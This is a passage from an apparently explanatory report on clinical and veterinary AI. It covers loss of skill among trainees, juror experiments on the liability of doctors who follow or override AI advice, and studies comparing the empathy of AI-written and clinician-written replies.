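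By contrast, *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, cites growing evidence that people learn more shallowly with AI tools than when they direct their own study. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because students learn differently from a tool that corrects their answers than from one that supplies them. But the same chatbot can do either, and a tired student will be tempted to ask for the answer.

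### What schools are doing

In AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Wachter proposes tools that make trainees give their own answer before the AI criticises it. He also wants students to learn to write a note before they get an AI scribe, and schools to test them without AI before gradually letting them use it. UCSF is developing *MorningReportAI* (2026) to give students more practice at working from a patient's symptoms to a list of possible diagnoses. *Flight rules for clinical AI* goes further and suggests that trainees should not use AI tools for patient care until they have reached basic competence.

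Other teachers have changed their classes, according to AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*. Rohini Ganjoo at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho at the University of Georgia has written guidance telling students to think for themselves before using AI, then reflect on whether it helped. The University of Missouri's revised curriculum may have students identify which parts of an AI's output are accurate and which are made up.

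Veterinary schools have tried similar exercises. *Surveyed veterinary students in Australia find ChatGPT practical and relevant* (Worthing, Roberts and Šlapeta, 2024) describes one at the University of Sydney, where second-year students researched an animal pathogen themselves and then wrote a critical analysis of ChatGPT's account of it. The order matters because students who research first have something to check the chatbot against. Colorado State spends part of its veterinary orientation on how to use AI and lets students in its teaching hospital use it for notes and practice tests.

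Marking students on how well they question AI is sensible, but that skill may be hard to teach. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a finding by Waldock and colleagues that medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after training. Spotting an error in a list of diagnoses requires knowledge of the diseases, which a course on AI won't provide.

Many students get no such course. Hill cites a 2026 national survey of US medical students in which 88.7% used ChatGPT and 31.6% reported any formal teaching about AI. A Canadian medical student complains in *The outsourcing of thought to artificial intelligence* that medical education has no guidelines, rules or warnings on AI. Pouncy writes that most veterinary schools have either banned AI or said nothing about it, so students use it anyway "with zero guidance". He wants schools to teach where AI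 fails, including when its wrong answers sound confident.

Surveys suggest that veterinary students know this gap exists. According to *Curriculum framework for artificial intelligence literacy in veterinary education*, most describe themselves as only moderately knowledgeable about AI, and many want courses on it. *Perceptions of AI in veterinary medicine* surveyed 79 students, teachers and veterinarians in Hong Kong and found that 18% had received formal training in AI and 79% wanted some. These figures are self-reported, and students who rate their knowledge as good may also be the ones who trust chatbots most. The figures also become outdated quickly. *Artificial intelligence in veterinary education* (Oropesa, Mendo-Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 340 students in Spain and Portugal in the 2023–24 academic year, when chatbots were much weaker.

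### If the tool is better and always there

Perhaps the loss of skill doesn't matter. Wachter can no longer read a map, and he says that's fine. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives a medical example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System. He used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

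Chehade's example shows that a profession can safely lose a skill once new technology also covers the emergencies that required it. Clinical AI doesn't yet cover such emergencies everywhere. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) reports that a team of American residents in Uganda lost power while depending on an AI tool. Eric Poon of Duke Health told a Newsweek conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

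For routine work, outages are a weaker objection to relying on AI than they first seem. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the randomised trials, and reliance on it lowers detection by six points when it is off, as in Poland. A clinic would still find more adenomas unless the AI was off for more than about 57% of its colonoscopies. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that the trials exaggerate the benefit, the clinic would have less to gain. But most colonoscopies can also wait until the software is working again. Emergency clinicians have the best reason to practise without AI, because they can't postpone treating a dog with a twisted stomach.

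Unusual patients are a weaker argument for human skill than they used to be, because AI now does much better than general physicians on difficult published cases. A rare disease that the software gets wrong may also be one that the clinician has never seen. Losing skill is a more serious problem where a tool has a known weakness. Two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, wrote in response to the Polish study that colonoscopy software does little to help doctors find serrated polyps, which can also become cancerous. They fear that doctors will start to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. If so, doctors would miss serrated polyps even with the AI on and working normally.

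An AI's performance can also decline as patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Bedside skill offers little protection against this. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that staff using the Michigan sepsis model did not detect its faults in routine use. A hospital that audits its AI needs skilled people to supply correct diagnoses to compare its output with, but not every doctor needs that skill.

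The number of clinicians who must keep the skill therefore depends largely on what the rules require. If hospitals let AI read some scans alone, a small group of experts could audit it. If the law and professional bodies keep requiring a clinician to review each recommendation, every reviewer needs to be skilled enough to disagree with the AI for sound reasons. A standard of care based on custom would not guarantee that level of skill. If most colonoscopists became less careful on days without AI, a patient whose adenoma was missed on such a day would have to compare her doctor with colleagues who had declined just as much.

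Wachter thinks students no longer need to memorise the Krebs cycle, a chain of chemical reactions in cells, or the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs, but must remain expert at diagnosis, "at least for now". As a model for keeping experienced clinicians in practice, he points to the simulator tests that airline pilots have to pass every six months. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly want hospitals to schedule work with the AI off and to measure performance separately with and without it.

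Wachter also suggests that the AI could occasionally prompt the clinician for an opinion before showing its own output. For example, a veterinary practice could hide its fracture software's mark on every tenth radiograph until the veterinarian has recorded her reading. After a year, the practice would know how well she reads radiographs without help, if someone had also followed up the dogs to check her readings.

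## How jurors judge clinicians who follow or override AI

In an American malpractice trial, expert witnesses describe competent care, but a jury usually decides whether the defendant provided it. Courts have heard too few cases involving AI to show how juries will treat them, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary ones.

### A chemotherapy dose

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested the puzzle of Oldrug and Newdrug in an experiment on about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an approved program called Oncology-AI to suggest chemotherapy doses. The program recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient.

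Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. The average ratings were:

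| AI recommends | Doctor | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrides | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual | Follows | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Overrides | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The Americans in 2020 gave more weight to whether the doctor followed the AI than to the dose she gave, although only the dose would matter on the usual legal analysis. Whichever dose she gave, her rating was 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, while giving the standard dose raised her rating by only 0.68 points. So a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice was rated higher than one who overrode the AI and gave the standard dose.

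Most participants seem to have considered both the AI and usual care, so these averages probably don't reflect two camps that each cared about only one. The ratings for each version clustered around a single peak, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint for importance. The same pattern appeared when Tobia and colleagues asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, so it might hold in states that still judge doctors by custom.

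Hindsight may explain part of the result. Because the treatment always did harm, the AI turned out to be right whenever the doctor overrode it and wrong whenever she followed it. Participants may have been punishing doctors for rejecting good advice rather than for overriding the AI as such. A real jury would have the same hindsight, though, because patients don't sue when an override turns out well.

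The incentive to follow AI looked smaller in 2023 than it had three years earlier, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI use became more common. Among Americans that year, following the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The doctor who followed an unusual recommendation and the doctor who rejected one got statistically equivalent ratings. Differences between the samples could explain some of the drop. In both years, the lowest rating went to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation and gave the unusual dose.

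The German doctors' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. These doctors judged the hypothetical doctor more leniently than either group of laypeople did. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. All of them worked at university hospitals, so they may be more comfortable with such tools than the typical court expert. Still, American juries also hear from doctors, and an expert with these views would help the defense of a clinician who had followed a bad recommendation.

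### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, led a study of diagnosis, published in NEJM AI in June 2025, that used two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist misses a brain bleed in a stroke patient, who suffers irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist misses a lung cancer on a CT scan, and the patient dies after a delay in treatment. The 1,334 participants were adults living in the US, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

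Bernstein's team randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In two, the AI, like the radiologist, found nothing, and one of these versions gave participants the tool's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. In the other two, the AI correctly flagged the abnormality, and one of these gave participants the false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false.

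In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants in the lung cancer case were also more likely to side with the plaintiff when the radiologist had contradicted the AI, and 78.7% did so, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

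The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but the share of jurors who sided against him was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when no AI was used. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". He got no comparable benefit when the AI agreed with him. In that version 50% of jurors sided against him, compared with 56% when no AI was used, a gap too small to count as protection.

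Some of the penalty may be fair, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look hard at the scan. Bernstein suspects that people also think of AI as "magic" that "gets everything perfect". The results support him, since fewer participants blamed the radiologist for contradicting the AI in the versions that told them how often its alarms were false.

When the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate also helped the radiologist, reducing the share who sided with the plaintiff from half to a third. Participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if it was also missed by a tool that is seldom wrong when it calls a scan clear.

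### What an error rate tells a jury

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans, and 2% of the patients have the disease. The tool flags 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 900 of the 1,000 scans correctly, so the plaintiff's lawyer can truthfully say that it is 90% accurate and that it flagged this patient. A juror who hears only that will probably think the radiologist ignored a warning with a 90% chance of being right. But 98 of the 116 people flagged are healthy, so a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of the alarms. The defence can truthfully say that about five in six are false.

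An override is therefore weak evidence of carelessness without some account of how the radiologist read the scan. A careless glance would still be wrong, because 18 of the flagged people are ill.

The lawyers would also argue about which patients to count, because a tool's alarms are more often right where the disease is common. The man in the lawsuit had stroke symptoms, so an expert who applied the 2% figure to him would mislead the jury in the radiologist's favour.

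A defendant can use these numbers only if somebody has collected them. A hospital that avoids auditing its software because a plaintiff might use the results against it may deprive its own doctors of a good defence. The veterinarian with the limping terrier would have trouble making this defence, because makers of veterinary AI seldom publish the figures.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group next asked whether a radiologist could avoid the penalty by working differently. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in 2026, 282 people read a new version of the brain bleed case, in which a 50-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flags his scan, the radiologist sees no bleed, and another doctor gives him t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse.

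Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. Of these, 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care. The other half read that he had looked at the scan first without AI and then with the AI's result, and had reached the same conclusion both times. Only 53% of them thought he had failed in his duty. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that this is close to the level in the earlier study when there was no AI.

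Participants judged the radiologist more leniently when he read the scan twice, even though he missed the bleed both times. They may have given him credit for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it, or for taking an extra look. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so a hospital that has its radiologists record a quick first impression might not get the same benefit as one that pays for two full readings.

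It is also unclear whether double reading is safer for patients. In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered written cases before seeing a chatbot's advice were no more accurate than physicians who saw the advice first. Those cases were very different from brain scans, and a second reading may well catch some bleeds. But a hospital could adopt double reading because juries like it, without checking whether it makes patients safer. Sheppard, a co-author of the Nature Health study, told AJMC (2026) that "liability is only one concern" in practising medicine.

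### From one reader to twelve jurors

These experiments are better at comparing versions of a case than at predicting verdicts. Doctors win most malpractice trials in the United States, so the 56% figure for a radiologist who did not use AI does not estimate his chance of losing. Participants read a short account, sometimes with a sentence or two on the legal standard or the tool's error rate. Real jurors would hear each side's experts, and the defence would have days to explain why a radiologist might reasonably dismiss an AI flag.

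Real jurors also have to reach a verdict together, which could enlarge the AI penalty. If each member of a randomly drawn twelve-person jury has a 56% chance of favouring the plaintiff, a majority will initially favour the plaintiff in about 56% of juries. If each has a 73% chance, that happens in about 92%. If juries usually reached the verdict that most of their members first favoured, a moderate difference in opinion would therefore become a large difference in verdicts. A persuasive juror who understood false alarms could instead reduce the penalty.

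Online participants may also pay less attention. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks. The results held with those people included, which is reassuring because real jurors may also misunderstand the facts.

Most claims settle before a jury hears them, but jurors' opinions still affect settlement amounts because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. If a win at trial would bring $1 million, raising the plaintiff's chance of winning from 56% to 73% adds $170,000 to the claim's expected value.

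The radiology experiments asked only about the radiologist, but in a real case the patient might also sue the hospital or the software company. Jurors may want to blame the software itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of accidents outside medicine, 36% of mock jurors did. When they learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, some moved that blame to its user or to the victim.

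A more important gap for the question of deference is that the studies don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery. In Bernstein's studies, the radiologists' errors were all missed findings. The chemotherapy experiments suggest that jurors might be fairly forgiving, but those experiments concern a choice of dose, and jurors may have less sympathy for a radiologist who reports a tumour that isn't there.

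### What doctors may do about it

If doctors believe these results, they have a reason to defer to the AI when they disagree with it. Correct overrides can go unnoticed, but one that goes wrong may lead to a lawsuit in which the AI's flag is used as evidence. Accepting a wrong recommendation looks safer for the doctor, at least in the chemotherapy case.

They could also order another test. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians protect themselves by ordering follow-up scans and exams that cost money and make patients anxious. In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose the radiologist would have spotted 16 of the 18 flagged patients who have the disease and cleared all 98 who don't. If she orders another scan whenever she disagrees with a flag, she will order 100 to find two more patients.

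Whether that is defensive or sensible depends on the disease. If patients are about to get a drug that could make a small bleed fatal, finding a bleed in two out of a hundred may be enough to justify testing them all. A hundred biopsies would be harder to justify for the same yield. The terrier's repeat X-ray is inexpensive and fairly harmless, and it would be good practice even if no owner had ever sued. A court won't learn much from a doctor's motive, because the same test can protect both her and the patient.

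None of these juror studies measured whether doctors behave this way. Liu and Wu (2026) come closer in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, which reports an experiment on 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese survey platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's answer and could then revise their own. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, about the same as the 59.2% in a control group. Those who instead received prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right.

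Each group had only 24 physicians, and a statement on a survey website is much less frightening than a lawsuit. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that liability alone will make doctors check more carefully. The prompts look more useful, though Liu and Wu warn that doctors may stop noticing them after a while.

Bernstein proposes giving jurors the error rates and reading the scan twice. Double reading takes more time, and many hospitals bought the software to save time. A hospital could reserve it for scans where a miss would be catastrophic, such as those taken before a patient receives a clot-dissolving drug.

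None of these experiments involved veterinarians, who have more to fear from a licensing board than from a jury. Boards usually include members of the profession, so they may react more like the German doctors than like the American public. If so, a board might be lenient towards a vet who followed bad AI advice, perhaps more lenient than is consistent with the Royal College's demand for scrutiny.

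An owner also has to decide whether to complain. *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes a study of patients' reactions in which participants said they would be less likely to complain if the doctor had combined the AI's output with an independent assessment. The terrier's veterinarian did that when she pressed the leg and read the radiographs herself, but the owner will know this only if she tells them.

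## Whether AI can supply compassion

Clinicians who say that AI cannot supply compassion could mean that its words sound cold, that people don't feel cared for once they know a machine wrote the words, that its kindness does nothing for people's health, or that it feels nothing for them. Each claim could be true even if the others are false. Most of the research is about the first claim, which is the easiest to test but probably matters least to the veterinary educators' argument.

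### How the words compare

In 2023 Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers. They had ChatGPT answer the same questions and asked health professionals to rate both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. The raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

Many similar comparisons followed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies, and in 13 of them at least one AI model scored significantly higher than the clinicians. Both exceptions were in dermatology. Across the studies with usable figures, AI led by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. A randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time.

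These ratings have serious weaknesses. In every study, the raters judged only written text, so a clinician's voice, face and hands could not affect the scores. The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public or people standing in for patients, and none of them had asked the original question. Only one of the 15 studies used a validated measure, although Jeremy Howick, who co-wrote the review, says in his University of Leicester article that the raters used validated tools. The other 14 often relied on a single question about how empathetic the reply was.

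In that study, stand-ins for patients scored ChatGPT 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50. That lead is only 0.15 standard deviations, so the AI's reply would score higher about 54% of the time. The study used just four patient emails and an early version of ChatGPT, so it can't overturn the others, but it is a reason to suspect that the homemade scales exaggerate the gap.

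Some of AI's lead probably comes from having more time. In one study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full-length replies beat those of the surgical staff, but its brief replies did not clearly do so. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had research assistants analyse 65 pairs of replies from the Reddit study without telling them that a chatbot was involved. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance and more signs of listening, but the largest difference was in how rushed the writer seemed, which the assistants scored at 2.42 out of 3 for the physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT.

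In *A Sentiment-Based Comparison of AI and Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Palliative Care*, the US palliative care organisation CAPC describes a trial in which people with cancer rated statements written by AI and by palliative care physicians. The researchers kept the statements to a standard length, and 72.4% of the patients still preferred the AI's, so length can't fully explain the preference. The AI's wording was uniformly positive, while the physicians' was more negative.

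Frightened people may like cheerful wording even when it isn't what they need to hear. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, notes that replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and were potentially more harmful. If the owner of the Labrador with bone cancer asked whether painkillers alone would give the dog a good year, the most comforting answer would be yes, but it would be false.

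### When people know who wrote the reply

Most of those raters did not know which replies came from AI, but a patient or pet owner often will. Ruben and colleagues therefore showed 1,454 American adults one of the Reddit questions with one reply, and told them, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Participants imagined that they were the patient and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

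| Actual author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the actual author shifted scores by about one point, while changing the label shifted them by about 0.3. With accurate labels, ChatGPT still scored higher than the physicians, 3.30 to 2.58.

Patients reacted similarly to the kind of message a hospital sends through its online portal. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system read replies about a repeat prescription, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's replies higher than human ones, by 0.43 points for feeling cared for and 0.30 for satisfaction. Telling them that AI, rather than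 their clinician, had written the reply reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points. The researchers did not detect a larger reduction for the possible cancer than for the prescription. But the scan they read about was hypothetical, and they might mind AI's involvement more if the scan were their own.

The label seems to matter more when people want emotional support. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. Participants who believed that a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) gives the effect in the first experiment as 0.34 standard deviations, and reports an effect of 0.47 when the experiment was repeated with a different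 AI model and 272 people. With either effect, a reply labelled as human would get a higher rating than one labelled as AI roughly six times in ten.

People's main doubt about AI is whether it cares about them. Rubin and colleagues found that labelling a reply as human or AI mattered most when the reply emphasised shared feelings and care. In Zhao's experiment, the label clearly affected whether the writer seemed to share the person's feelings and to care, but had a weaker and uncertain effect on whether the writer seemed to understand.

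Studies disagree about whether AI keeps its lead over humans when people are told truthfully which responses came from AI. It kept its lead on medical questions, but *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports a tie in an experiment on emotional support. In a study of therapy transcripts, people rated the human therapy well above the AI's once they knew which was which, according to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. The results may differ because someone worried about a blood pressure reading mostly needs a clear and patient explanation, whereas therapy depends more on a sense that somebody cares.

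The human's skill matters too. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine a series of events and choose each time whether a human or an AI would reply. The replies were always labelled truthfully. In three experiments, participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. In the experiment where undergraduates wrote the human replies, the AI's empathy rating was 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was only 0.18 points when the human replies came from crisis responders and other people whose writing the researchers had selected for its quality.

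In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's words under a physician's name were rated highest, which gives clinics an incentive to hide their use of AI. If Duke's 0.13-point difference is typical, the benefit of hiding it would be small. Hiding it could also backfire, because Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped with a reply presented as human thought it less empathic. Once clients know that a practice passes off AI messages as its own, they may also doubt messages its staff did write, such as a vet's handwritten condolence card.

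When Cavalier and colleagues asked how to disclose the use of AI, a third of respondents ranked this wording first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The wording is honest if Dr. T. wrote or reworked the message, but if she only pressed "send", it credits her with attention she never gave the patient.

### Whether kindness makes patients healthier

Patients with empathic doctors do somewhat better, at least in chronic pain. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* (Licciardone, Tran and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,470 American adults with long-term back pain for a year. The patients rated their doctors on the same validated scale, from 10 to 50, and the researchers compared patients whose doctors scored at least 30 with the rest. After adjustment for age, education, other illnesses and treatment, patients of the more empathic doctors averaged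 6.3 out of 10 for pain, against 6.7 for the others, and 14.9 out of 24 for disability, against 16.8. They were also less anxious and depressed, and slept better.

These differences are small, and empathy may not have caused them. Patients rated their doctors at the start, when some were already in more pain than others, and a person whose back never improves may well conclude that her doctor isn't listening. The researchers did not adjust for pain at the start because a doctor's earlier kindness might already have reduced it. That is a fair reason, but it leaves unclear whether empathy reduced pain or pain lowered the ratings. The gap also did not appear to widen during the year, as it might have if empathy were steadily helping, although the researchers had not designed the study to detect this. Depression was more common among patients of the less empathic doctors (62% against 55%), and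 it could lead someone to rate her doctor lower and her pain higher.

Licciardone and colleagues also report that empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. But patients on opioids had more pain than other patients, and those who had undergone surgery had more disability, presumably because people with worse backs are more likely to get these treatments. If this makes the comparison misleading about surgery, it could also be misleading about empathy.

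Randomised trials avoid this problem. Licciardone and colleagues cite a review of trials in which researchers varied how empathic practitioners were. The review found modest benefits for several conditions, but the evidence was of low quality and no trial tracked the effects of empathy for more than three weeks. Human empathy probably helps patients a little, but it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

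Trials of AI have found benefits without showing that empathy caused them. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports a 2026 trial in Shanghai with 268 men awaiting surgery for prostate cancer. About half received personalised AI answers to their questions as well as talking to a doctor. Their median anxiety score afterwards was 3.5 out of 21, compared with 6.5 for the others. But the patients had each asked about 13 questions, and getting practical information, such as how long he will need a catheter, may calm a patient whether or not the answer is kind.

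Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 university students to conversations with an AI, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, and again three months later, anxiety had fallen more in the AI group than in either of the others. Members of a therapy group share one therapist's attention, so the result doesn't show that the AI would match a therapist working with one person. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), which may describe the same students, adds that those who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more, and that this was indirectly linked to improvement. This is some evidence that the relationship matters, but students who are getting better may also feel closer to whatever they think is helping them.

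A better test would be to give every patient the same AI advice and remove the sympathetic sentences from half of the replies. If the patients who received the sympathetic version had less pain or anxiety two months later, the sympathy would be the most likely reason.

### Whether anyone has to feel it

These results cannot show whether AI feels anything. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people felt cared for by a human who did not exist, so feeling cared for is poor evidence that somebody cares. Judging doctors' empathy is also a problem, as Licciardone and colleagues note that earlier studies found no correlation between physicians' ratings of their own empathy and their patients' ratings of it.

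Some psychologists therefore want to set aside the question of whether AI's empathy is real. Wenger and colleagues explain that, on this view, what matters is whether the person feels comforted and understood, and AI has the advantage that it doesn't tire of listening. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a 2024 article, defends AI differently. It argues that Perry, a sceptic about AI empathy, merely assumes that only human activities are valuable to humans, and it suggests that people's attitudes to AI could change. It also argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy for a child is valuable whether or not the child recognises it as genuine.

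The example of the parent is also a reason not to judge care only by how comforted the recipient feels. In a clinic, much of what a compassionate person does goes unseen. A vet worried about the Labrador might ring the laboratory twice about his biopsy, or come in early to check on him, without his owner knowing. A rating of the vet's emails would not reflect this. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly concludes that appropriate language and accountable care need to be assessed separately.

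### What owners want when an animal is dying

None of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review concerned animals or their owners, so they are only a rough guide to veterinary practice. Surveys and interviews with owners give a better idea of what AI would have to supply.

In the survey by Kiss and colleagues, 106 owners who had been through a euthanasia decision added written comments. About 29% stressed the animal's quality of life, and 26% wanted clearer information, such as what the procedure involves, what the prognosis is and how the drugs work. Only 13% mentioned empathy or emotional support, and 11% mentioned calm surroundings or enough time to say goodbye. Owners whose vets were kind may not have thought to mention it, so the figures don't show that kindness matters less than information. But some owners wanted more explanation, and AI could help to provide it. The Labrador's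 owner, for example, could ask a chatbot at any hour, and more than once, whether the dog will feel the injection.

Owners also want things that are harder to put into a message. *Ethical and Practical Considerations Associated with Companion Animal Euthanasia* warns that a euthanasia that goes badly, for instance because the animal makes unusual sounds, can traumatise the owner. Preventing this takes good sedation and a steady hand. The review also says that owners reasonably expect emotional support, including, if the vet can give it sincerely, reassurance that they made the right decision, and that this eases their guilt.

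The condition about sincerity matters because a chatbot that reassures every owner gives this one no information about her own decision. The vet has felt the Labrador's hips, and her opinion that it is time carries weight partly because she could have said it was too soon.

Cat owners in *What Would You Do?*, an interview study, called a vet good if they felt that she understood them or genuinely cared, and if she got on with the cat. One owner trusted her vet's opinion above anyone else's because the vet was "in it for the animals", not for the money. Owners were unhappy with vets who kept referring to their notes, which made them seem inexperienced. A vet who reads out sympathetic phrases that software has put on her screen could easily give the same impression.

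Owners might welcome AI more after the pet has died. Grief for a pet can be as intense as grief for a person, but *A National Survey of Companion Animal Owners’ Self-Reported Methods of Coping* points out that it usually comes without a funeral, bereavement leave or visits from neighbours. An owner who lives alone may have nobody to tell. Judging by Wenger and colleagues' experiments, she would probably rather hear from a person, but might still find an AI's reply comforting if she tried it.

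### Whether AI leaves more time for people

AI could also help indirectly, by doing other work and leaving clinicians more time for compassion. In the Shanghai trial, doctors whose patients had used the AI reported a much lower workload, and their conversations before surgery took 10.8 minutes on average instead of 19.4. But the time saved was time spent talking to men about to have cancer surgery. When people say that AI will free doctors to be more humane, they usually mean nearly the opposite, that doctors will have more time to talk to patients. The shorter conversations may still have been a good exchange, since the patients were calmer even so.

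Software that drafts replies to patients takes over one of the less popular parts of a clinician's job. Cavalier and colleagues cite a survey from one health system, where clinicians reported less burnout and a lighter task load after it introduced such drafts. A less exhausted doctor may well be kinder, but the survey covered only clinicians, so it did not measure whether patients found them kinder.

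It is hard to find out how the time saved by note-writing software is used. Suppose the software saves a vet three minutes on each of 20 consultations, or an hour a day. Her practice could book four more 15-minute appointments, lengthen the existing ones from 15 minutes to 18, or let her go home on time. It could also keep the hour free for the one owner that day who has to decide whether to have a dog put down. A study that measured only how much less the vet typed could not distinguish between these uses. Researchers would also have to time her conversations and ask the owners how she treated them.
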